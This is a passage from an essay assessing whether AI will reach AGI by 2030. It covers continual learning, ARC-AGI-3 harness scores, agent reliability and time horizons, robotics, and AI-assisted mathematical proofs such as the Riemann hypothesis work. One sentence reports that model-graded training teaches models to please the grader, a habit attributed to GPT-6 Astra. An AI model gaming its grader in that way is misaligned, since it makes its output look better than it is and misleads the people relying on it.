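Marcus has a list of ten tasks for AI, which comes from a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed that success on eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. They say that ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, two need an expert and four test the best humans. This grouping seems to match the order of the list.

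| Human level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; do much the same for a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
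| The best humans | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on progress in hardware.

Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September 2026, the day the model launched, that he knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. A few days later, according to Business Today, he said that Astra met one or two of the points in his definition of AGI. Those points seem most likely to be the video games and the proofs. He has raised his opinion of what AI can do but still concludes that Astra falls short of AGI. This is his own assessment, not a ruling by the bet's judges.

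Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. The objection is fair if AGI means Legg's minimal AGI, for which only the first four tasks matter much, but less fair under Hassabis's definition.

Marcus has also argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, with explicit objects and rules, and he felt vindicated when Astra wrote such models for itself while playing unfamiliar games. But this result may also weaken the sceptical case. If a company can get symbolic models out of a system descended from language models, it may already be overcoming one supposed obstacle to AGI. Marcus replies that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how Astra works or how robust this ability is, and he expects it to do best where a program can check the answer.

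### Karpathy's change of tone

Karpathy helped found OpenAI and later led Tesla's Autopilot team. In October 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that the industry was pretending its coding agents were amazing when they were "slop". In that interview he named continual learning and the ability to use a computer well among the capabilities still missing. Twyman recalls in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that Karpathy thought AGI would take about another decade.

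Karpathy began to sound different within ten weeks. *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) quotes a post from 26 December in which he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to use Claude to speed up pre-training research. According to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he wrote in October that the most advanced agents could do in weeks what would once have taken some of the industry's most experienced people years. He said the few people with access to them felt "the vertigo of the curve going vertical".

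He gives no new date for AGI in these remarks, so it would be wrong to say he has withdrawn the old one. But citing "a decade away" as his present view would be at least as misleading. His employer's leaders forecast early dates, which may affect what he says now, although the change began five months before he joined. In the October post he also said most professionals still see only a modest benefit from AI.

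Of the three, only LeCun still makes the case he made a year ago. The problems they named are easier to assess than the people themselves, and continual learning is probably the hardest problem.

### Why a model doesn't learn from its work

A model's weights don't change when it answers a question. Changing them takes a separate calculation, which compares the output with a target and works backwards to find how much to adjust each weight. In ordinary use there is often no target, because nobody tells the model the right answer.

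Developers have practical reasons to keep the weights fixed, too. One set of weights serves many customers, so training on one company's work would change the model for all of them and might reveal that company's secrets. Developers also test a model for safety before release, and the tests mean less if the model then changes every day.

The deeper technical problem is that new training can erase old skills. A model with only two weights is enough to show how. Suppose it computes

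answer = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂,

and both weights start at 1. It has one old skill: for the input (1, 1) it correctly answers 2. We now want it to answer 3 for the input (1, 0), where at present it answers 1. Since *x*₂ is zero in the new example, training on that example changes only *w*₁, which rises to 3. The new answer is now right, but the answer for (1, 1) has become 4.

The model could have kept both skills, since weights of 3 and −1 give the right answer on both examples. Training on the two examples together would find those weights, but training on the new one alone did not, because the calculation left out the old one. Researchers call this loss of an earlier skill catastrophic forgetting. The obvious fix is to mix old examples in with the new ones, but for a large model this can mean repeating an expensive part of its training whenever there is something to learn.

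Researchers have made progress on reducing how much a model forgets when it learns something new. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on new facts, then retested it on older general-knowledge questions. Ordinary training lowered its score on the old questions by 89%. When they changed only a small set of weights closely tied to the new facts, the model learned the facts equally well and its score on the old questions fell by 11%. That is a large improvement, but an employee learns something every day, and a model's losses could add up if it did the same. If each round of training lowered the score by another 11%, ten rounds would leave about 31% of the original (0.89¹⁰). The study also trained the model only on facts, which are easier to learn than how to do a job.

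*A Definition of AGI* treats memory as one of ten basic parts of human cognition and adapts tests designed for people to measure each part. It gave GPT-4 an overall score of 27% and GPT-5 57%, and named long-term memory storage as a critical weakness. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the overall figure is out of date, but the weakness remains because developers still ship models whose weights stay fixed.

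### What developers use instead

The simplest substitute is a longer context window. Suppose an office worker takes in and produces 50,000 words a day, counting conversations, documents and her own thoughts. That is roughly 67,000 tokens, so a window of a million tokens holds about 15 working days. A year at the job would need a window about 15 times as large. Unless developers find shortcuts, the computing needed to compare every token with every other grows with the square of the length, so 15 times the text needs 225 times as many comparisons.

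Stored notes take up less room in the context window because retrieval software puts back only those that best match the task. This works well for facts, such as which client dislikes phone calls. It works less well when the system fails to look up a note it needs, or when the knowledge is hard to put into words, such as how to teach well.

Compaction is a third method. When the context window fills up, the model summarises the older material and continues from the summary. Each summary loses something, and the losses can add up. If each one kept 95% of what would matter later, 20 in a row would keep about 36% (0.95²⁰). A careful system would do better by protecting its most important notes. The best evidence on how well this can work comes from a set of video games.

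### ARC-AGI-3, with and without a memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, abstract, turn-based games that the player has never seen and that come without instructions. The player has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tried the games on about 500 members of the public before launch and reports that people can solve all of them. The score reflects both the share of games an AI wins and how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline.

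ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model in two versions of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next and compacts the record when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
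|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the lower rows, Astra did almost as well with no extra reasoning as with the most, as long as its memory was intact. Without that memory, more reasoning usually helped a lot, probably because Astra spent much of it working out again what it had already understood.

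OpenAI had seen this in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

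Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. Perhaps a model that cannot think in private has to put more of what it knows into its notes, which the harness keeps. If so, part of the 37-point gap between the headline scores reflects poor note-taking, which ordinary training could improve. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% with the adapter in November. That Standard score closed about a fifth of the gap between Astra's and a perfect one in under three months.

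ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which ARC Prize also uses to compare companies on equal terms. OpenAI thinks tests should use the same settings as its customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the 99.9% was earned by an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter proprietary, but The Next Web says that any developer can use its features, and OpenAI's July post recommends them to developers. The Next Web also reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

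OpenAI has the stronger argument about the score. People keep their train of thought between moves, and someone who lost it each time would play badly too. Even the 62.7% is not obviously below an ordinary person's level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, because although people can solve every game, not everyone solves all of them efficiently. Astra was scored on different games, so this comparison is only rough.

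Sceptics have the stronger argument about continual learning. Astra's weights were the same after the last game as before the first, so, as Forrester puts it, "the learning dies with the run." The adapter let Astra remember a game until it ended, which is roughly what people mean by working memory. A job also requires someone to improve over months. ARC Prize itself warns that the games have fixed rules and a closed set of goals, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

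### Ninety-nine per cent reliable

An agent that does long tasks has many chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and mistakes are independent and fatal, its chance of getting through 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

LeCun has used a version of this calculation against language models for years, treating each generated token as a step. An agent needs to be right about 99.3% of the time at each step to finish half of its 100-step tasks, and 99.9% of the time to finish 90% of them. In his 2025 interview, Karpathy said that in his work on self-driving cars, every extra nine of reliability had taken about as much effort as the one before. At that rate, turning an impressive demonstration into a dependable worker would be slow, even if the demonstration came early.

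The calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that can check its work. If it catches and fixes 90% of its mistakes, an error rate of 1% per step becomes 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Coding agents can often do this by running the code, but an agent that negotiates with a supplier may not discover a mistake for months.

Real failures also don't seem to be independent. METR measures how long a software task can be, in skilled-human time, before a model's success rate drops to 50% or to 80%. When it first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. If the model had simply had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute, the 80% horizon would have been

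289 × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 93 minutes.

The measured figure is less than a third of that, so Opus 4.5 failed at more short tasks than the simple calculation predicts and completed more long ones. OpenAI's figures for its own agents suggest something similar. The agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. If errors built up at a steady rate, they should have succeeded at about 0.46², or 21%, of tasks twice as long. They actually succeeded at 35%.

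This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that AI will do long projects, because length alone doesn't make the model fail. But the model fails at some quite short tasks, and a user may not know in advance which ones, so it is harder to rely on. Failing a single ordinary task of that kind would be enough to fail Legg's test.

Tests of recent models show the same unevenness. Live Science reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same overall score as Sol, but found that it had got worse at customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents. On the firm's knowledge test, its hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, a big improvement but still far too high. thezvi says Astra has very high intelligence but very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. His evidence is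 mostly users' reactions, which differ a lot. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. That is only a prediction, but it seems a safe one.

The trend supports early dates much more than the present level does. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 27 minutes in November 2025 to more than 10,000 hours by the end of 2030, or about five years of full-time work. If it doubled every seven months instead, roughly METR's longer-run rate for the 50% horizon, it would reach about 190 hours, or nearly five weeks. An agent that could complete five-week tasks four times out of five would be extremely useful,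 but few people would call it AGI on that basis.

It is hard to tell which path models are on. METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The longest horizons matter most for a forecast of 2030, but METR can measure them least well. Moreover, its tasks come from software, where an agent can usually test what it has made.

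### Folding the laundry

LeCun's doubts about physical understanding are easiest to test with robots. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, against a previous best of 20%, and was also faster. He takes this as a sign that general methods with more computing power are overtaking methods designed specially for robots. The result is striking for a model that was not built mainly to control robots. But it leaves more than half of the benchmark unsolved, and a benchmark score does not show that a robot can work in a stranger's house.

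In November 2026, Ege Erdil expected that within a year AI would be able to control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). This is a bold prediction from someone whose median date for full automation is 2040, but it also implies that robots cannot yet do such jobs at that speed. If they can in 2027, only three years will remain until 2030 for them to become capable of plumbing, surgery and elite sport.

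This is perhaps the strongest reason to expect AGI after 2030 under definitions that require physical skill, such as Hassabis's at Davos or the AI Impacts survey's. Robots matter only indirectly under purely cognitive definitions. A system still has to understand what happens when somebody pushes a cup, but it can show that by answering questions or controlling a simulation. ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence that models can learn how a new world works by acting in it. But its worlds are turn-based and perfectly predictable, so it doesn't address LeCun's concern about the real world, where liquids spill and people change their minds.

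### Can developers work around the gaps?

People with shorter timelines often accept that the gaps exist but deny that closing them requires a new method. A system might do a person's work without learning the way a person does, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

Astra's use of tools shows how this might happen. In another harness, called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize let it write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols. It used another to compare its predictions with what it saw. If the system saves such programs, they can outlast the context window, and many copies of the model can use them later. In this respect software is better than human memory, because people can't copy skills directly from one another.

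The workaround covers only what a system can write down as code or instructions. That is a large share of programming, accounting and research, and a smaller share of managing people. Retraining can supply some of the rest. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, and each new model can learn from the work that earlier ones did, so users get a model that is better at the job every few months. But the developer can train only on work it has permission to use, and it can't retrain a frontier model for every employer.

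AI has passed supposed limits quickly, which also favours shorter timelines. According to Forrester, leading models scored about 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in the first half of the year Astra launched, and ARC Prize had guessed that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Anyone who had treated the benchmark as proof of a fundamental barrier would have been wrong within months.

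A sceptic can fairly answer that this record of AI overcoming its limits is biased. We notice that a limit has been overcome when there is a benchmark for it, and a benchmark includes a way to score results, which reinforcement learning also needs. Skills that nobody knows how to score don't get benchmarks, so the record leaves them out. If half of the missing skills were easy to score and AI had since learned all of those, the record would look perfect even though AI still lacked the other half.

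The remaining failures suggest that a fair amount of the problem lies in work that is hard to score automatically. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business workflows, according to Business Standard, even though such workflows are easier to score than most of what managers do. Programs can score far more than they could two years ago, though, partly because models now grade other models' work. This lets training cover more tasks, but it also teaches models to please the grader, a habit that thezvi complains of in Astra.

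On present evidence, memory within a single task no longer looks like a serious obstacle to AGI by 2030. Reliability is improving fast enough that it could plausibly be sufficient by then, or still fall short. The sceptics' case is strongest on lasting skill, because no company has shown that any of the useful substitutes can fully replace it. A convincing test would be to give a model an ordinary office job for three months without retraining it, then compare it with a fresh copy that has the same notes. If the experienced model did no better, everything it had learned would be in the notes, leaving open whether notes can ever hold as much as a good employee learns in that time.

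## Whether AI can produce original ideas

A model that learned on the job as well as a good employee would still fall short of AGI as Hassabis defines it, because his definition includes the ability to invent a theory of physics, which few jobs require. At Davos in January 2026, in remarks that Marcus reproduces, he said that today's systems were "nowhere near" that kind of creativity, and that it didn't matter how many Erdős problems they solved. (Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of open questions, and AI companies often test their models on them.) Ten months later, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for 167 years. Whether this meets Hassabis's standard depends on which kind of creativity he meant.

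### From Move 37 to a new kind of art

People in this debate use "creativity" for at least five different achievements.

| Achievement | Example | What the inventor starts with | How people can tell that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surprising move | AlphaGo's Move 37 | Fixed rules and a fixed way to win | The player wins |
| The solution to a posed problem | AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes | A precise question | They compare it with experiments, or check the proof |
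| A fruitful conjecture | Riemann's, in 1859 | A field of study, but no question | Others find it worth working on, perhaps for decades |
| A new theory | Einstein's general relativity | Facts and principles that fit together badly | It explains them and predicts new ones |
| A new game or artistic genre | The game of Go, or Picasso's paintings | Almost nothing | People still want to play it or look at it generations later |

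AlphaGo played Move 37 in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. It placed a stone where hardly any expert would have, and went on to win the game. Hassabis regards the move as creative, but he wants a system that could invent Go itself. He also calls coming up with a breakthrough conjecture "much harder" than solving one.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) points out that people, unlike AI, seem to find it easier to come up with a conjecture than to prove it. One person thought of the Riemann hypothesis, and then nobody could prove it for more than a century and a half. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, calls the hypothesis almost a throwaway remark in a ten-page paper.

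Both views have some merit. A program could produce a million conjectures in an afternoon, but it is very hard to write one that will still occupy the best mathematicians 167 years later, and nobody can check at the time whether it will. The achievements in the table differ less in how much ingenuity they take than in how soon anyone can score the result. Since reinforcement learning depends on scores, we should expect AI to produce surprising moves and solutions first, as it has.

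### The Einstein test

Hassabis proposes the Einstein test as a way to find out whether a system can devise a new theory. It would work roughly like this:

1. Choose a discovery and a cut-off date some years before it. Hassabis has given two versions, one with knowledge up to 1901 for Einstein's work of 1905, and one with knowledge up to 1911 for general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.
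2. Train a new model from scratch on text from before the cut-off. Telling an existing model to ignore later physics would not work, because its weights already reflect it.
3. Give the model the puzzles that physicists knew about at the time, and let it work on them.
4. Have physicists judge whether it has produced the theory, rather than a stray remark that resembles it.

The two versions test different abilities. In 1905 Einstein published special relativity, according to which time passes at different rates for observers moving relative to each other. The training material of a model with knowledge only up to 1901 would include experiments that had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the "ether" that supposedly carried light. To arrive at special relativity, the model would have to drop the assumption that everyone shares the same time, which nearly all physicists took for granted.

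By the end of 1911, Einstein had published the central idea behind general relativity, that someone in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration, and had argued that gravity bends light. The mathematician Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into one geometry, and the mathematics of curved spaces went back to Riemann. A model trained on text up to that date would still have to find the right equations, which took Einstein four more years and a good deal of help. But its training text would contain most of the ideas it needed, along with a clear statement of what was missing. Passing this version of the test would be closer to solving a very hard problem that someone else had posed than to having the original idea.

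Both versions would be hard to run properly. Later knowledge can leak into the training text through a modern preface to an old book, an editor's footnote or a scan with the wrong date. If 0.001 per cent of an 80-billion-token collection came from after the cut-off, it would contain 800,000 tokens of later text, enough for several textbooks on relativity. Post-training also lets in later knowledge, because the example answers come from people who know modern physics or models trained on it.

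There is also too little early text. Göttlich and colleagues at the University of Zurich trained a family of historical models called Ranke-4B on about 80 billion tokens, with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946. A typical large model is trained on about 250 times as much. The group built the models so that historians could question them about past attitudes, and did not claim any scientific discovery for them. Even the earliest cut-off is too late for either version of Hassabis's test. If a model of this size had the right cut-off and failed the test, it might simply have been too weak to do physics.

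The person who writes the prompt can also give the answer away. The question "Could the speed of light be the same for every observer?" contains one of the two postulates of special relativity. An examiner can help less obviously by collecting 10,000 answers and picking the one most like Einstein's. The model would have made the guess, but an examiner who already knew the answer would have judged which guess was right.

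A clean pass would therefore be strong evidence that AI can devise theories, but a failure would be only weak evidence that it can't. A single pass could still result from luck or an undetected leak, so a good version of the test would use a dozen discoveries from different sciences.

Hassabis's other test, inventing a game as good as Go, doesn't require old training text. But no panel could establish in an afternoon that a new game was as deep as one people have played for more than 2,000 years. Software can do part of the judging. If programs that learn the new game by playing themselves stop improving after an hour, the game is probably shallow. In 2007 the game researcher Cameron Browne used a program called Ludi to breed new board games and rate them through automated play. One of them, Yavalath, later went on sale. It doesn't rival Go, but it is a good small game that people will buy,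 and a machine invented it long before large language models existed.

### Problems that people had posed

Unsolved problems in mathematics avoid the worst difficulty with the Einstein test, because nobody has written down their answers. But they only test problem solving, since a person has already chosen the question.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), Fields Medalist Tim Gowers observed that the model had relied on "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he thought that no human should get credit for the solution. This seems right, and we apply the same standard to people, who also learn most of their methods from others.

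OpenAI announced a much bigger result in early September, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The equations are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model took 88 hours to prove that the equations sometimes break down and give a fluid infinite speed. OpenAI said it had certified the proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of an argument.

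The credit is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Riemann proof, were using a particular method on a related one. Scientific American (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. If Buckmaster is right, the model still produced the proof, but part of the judgement about where to look came from him and Alpöge.

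OpenAI's proof allowed an outside force to act on the fluid. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a paper claiming that the equations can break down without such a force. They had not yet released a numerical certificate that their proof depends on when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) covered the paper.

Between these two announcements, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI had warned the others could contain errors. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) puts the number of significant results at 706. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, with a 199-page explanation that the model also wrote. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many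 familiar ideas in it. He said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that people had toyed with them but perhaps hadn't had "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to put them together.

The number of problems an AI solves means little without the number it attempted. Epoch AI tried GPT-6 Astra on 68 open Erdős problems, and the model solved 2 of them on a fixed budget. The reported total across all attempts was 5. At the rate of 2 in 68, getting 722 results would take about 24,500 problems. OpenAI's unreleased model was presumably stronger than Astra or had much more computing power, and someone may have picked promising problems for it. Still, the comparison is a reason not to infer from the October release that AI can now solve most of the problems it tries.

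### Two attempts on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a formula from Riemann's teacher, Carl Friedrich Gauss, predicts about 78,627, or 129 too many. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, which for a million is 1,000. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs for which the function equals zero. He proposed that all the zeros that matter for primes lie on a single line.

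Claude made a first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, with almost no human guidance. ČT24's *AI zkusila vyřešit Riemannovu hypotézu. Výsledek naznačuje, jak může brzy vypadat věda* gives Anthropic's account. Jarred Sumner, a developer at the company, asked an unreleased version of the model to work on the problem and left the mathematical decisions to it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When told to try again, it spent about a day and a half coordinating some 60 copies of itself. Two copies came up with the ideas that mattered, 13 contributed supporting ideas, 30 followed approaches that failed, 13 checked the others' work, and two helped write up the results. Sumner mostly offered encouragement, which Anthropic thinks may have helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that the problem could be solved.

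Claude showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, though it did not prove the hypothesis. In more than 50 years, mathematicians had raised that figure only to 41.6%. Two mathematicians at Anthropic, including Alpöge, examined the argument, and Claude worked with another employee to produce a version that Lean could check. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, said the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide", according to TechSpot. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that a model can have a good mathematical idea by itself. Sumner had asked about the full hypothesis, and Claude found a worthwhile smaller result that nobody had assigned it, although mathematicians had been working on that question for decades.

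The November proof is a far greater result, and a person contributed far more to it. Alpöge had planned to work on the problem since his student days. He and Claude spent about six weeks on it, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026). In his announcement, Alpöge (2026) writes that he thought of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and that he found the right setting for trying them on the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me".

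The starting point was a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. The core of Stepanov's method is a fact about polynomials, expressions such as *x*³ − 2*x* + 1. A polynomial whose highest power is *D* has at most *D* zeros, and a zero at which it vanishes *m* times over counts *m* times. So if a polynomial vanishes *m* times at every solution of some equation, then

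number of solutions ≤ *D*/*m*.

If *D* = 100 and *m* = 5, for example, there can be at most 20 solutions. Mathematicians detect these repeated zeros by differentiating, as in school calculus, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge was looking for a substitute. He and Claude examined chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift standing in for one repetition. Claude suggested that a sum over primes up to *X* would need about √*X* lifts, or about 1,000 for primes up to a million. Alpöge predicted that this one line would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the division of labour in the same way, though both accounts rely on Alpöge's own. He admits that his summary of the parts in which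 Claude was the expert "might make zero sense".

### How the proof was checked, and where it stands

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper, and said that a full written version came to more than 250,000 pages. He has since apologised for what International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) calls a joke about the page count.

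Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms of logic and mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The kernel doesn't check whether the statement at the top of the file correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, so reviewers used two independent tools to compare that statement with the version in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics.

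On 21 November, the organisation that develops Lean and the one behind Mathlib certified that the statement and the proof were correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran several proof checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology documented further checks, including one showing that the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. He had finished by 27 November, and Inc. Russia (2026) reports that the proof passed all the main tests.

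Luke Sernau of Anthropic, his colleagues and Claude have since cut the proof by 99.6%, to 76,000 lines, in a version published on 25 November, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the basic argument in 15 steps. A central idea is to build objects that are divisible by a very large number but can't be very large. For instance, a whole number divisible by 2²⁰ is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size, so if another argument shows that it is smaller than that, it must be zero.

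By 1 December reviewers had raised points of terminology and technique but had found no serious error in the proof. It had been written up in two versions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, both with a lot of help from AI, and nobody had independently reviewed either in full. No journal had published a readable account. The Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize. Its president said in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026) that the prize's rules date from "a pre-AI era".

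The proof could be wrong only through a very strange coincidence of bugs. In July, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet create a delicate proof of 150 pages, because language models fill the gaps with plausible filler. Four months later he was on the team that verified this proof. The situation changed largely because Lean rejects filler even when it looks plausible.

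### Does the proof contain a new idea?

Mathematicians care more about this than about whether the hypothesis is true, which most of them already assumed. Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, had said in March that a proof would need a new type of mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge repeats this remark and argues that Claude doesn't seem to have met the requirement. But Understanding AI quotes Tao as allowing for an alternative, "a new connection between two previously unconnected areas". Rubinstein's account fits that description fairly well, because it links the spread of the primes to theta functions and to elliptic curves, which number theorists study for quite different reasons.

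Keating thought at first glance that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann result. Maynard said it was too early to know how much of it was a deep conceptual breakthrough and how much relied on existing techniques. Buzzard's group of verifiers could confirm every step without being able to answer that question. Mathematicians call the missing part theory building, the invention of concepts that make a result understandable. Negative numbers are a simple example, because nobody can subtract three from two without them.

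On the evidence so far, the proof shows that a person and a model together can produce an original idea of the highest class. It is less clear how much of the originality came from the model. Quanta Magazine notes that the result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required Alpöge's expertise. In a press report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* (2026), Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. In August the model got part of the way without an expert's guidance, though it may also have improved by November.

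One useful experiment would be to give the November model only what was known on 1 October, with no guidance from Alpöge. The model must not have seen the answer, so Anthropic would have to use the old weights and cut off internet access.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released his own unfinished proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford, called it credible and without major gaps. If the proof holds up, one person could prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and Claude's contribution would look more like enormous speed and breadth than a kind of thinking that people can't do.

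### Physics and biology

The claims from other sciences are weaker, mostly because those sciences have nothing like Lean. Inc. Russia reports that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran worked with GPT-6 Astra on a new mathematical approach to quantum gravity, presented in an 83-page paper on 25 November. Another physicist, Nathaniel Craig, had used Astra to propose a way of describing the standard model of particle physics on a grid of points in space and time, a problem more than 50 years old. These are the closest examples in 2026 of AI helping with a new theory. But physicists are still debating the gravity paper, Craig says his approach needs more work, and it is unclear which ideas came from Astra.

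In September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the group may have taken the most original step, which was noticing that there was something to find. More generally, it is hard to credit a model with an idea because scientists tell models about unpublished work, and an outsider can't easily separate what the model inferred from what somebody typed in.

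### Research taste

In nearly all these cases, people chose the problem. Researchers call the ability to judge which questions and ideas are worth pursuing *research taste*. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes taste in mathematics as telling a correct but boring result from one that might change how people think about a whole area. Alpöge praises the good taste of the people at OpenAI who picked its problems, and says that one of their choices made him realise Navier–Stokes was about to be solved.

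Taste matters because ideas are cheap and testing them is expensive. Suppose that one idea in 500 is good, and that a model produces 650 of them, as Claude did in its failed first attempt. The chance that at least one is good is

1 − (499/500)⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 73%.

A good idea is no help unless someone can find it among the bad ones. Suppose a reviewer recognises every good idea but also approves 5% of the bad ones. On average she will approve 1.3 good ideas and about 32 bad ones, so only 4% of the ideas she approves will be good. Bad ideas do little harm in mathematics, where Lean can reject a false proof with almost no effort, but in biology each one might take a year of laboratory work to test. If the reviewer approved only 0.5% of the bad ideas, the good share would rise to 29%, the same improvement as if the model produced ten times as many good ideas among its bad ones.

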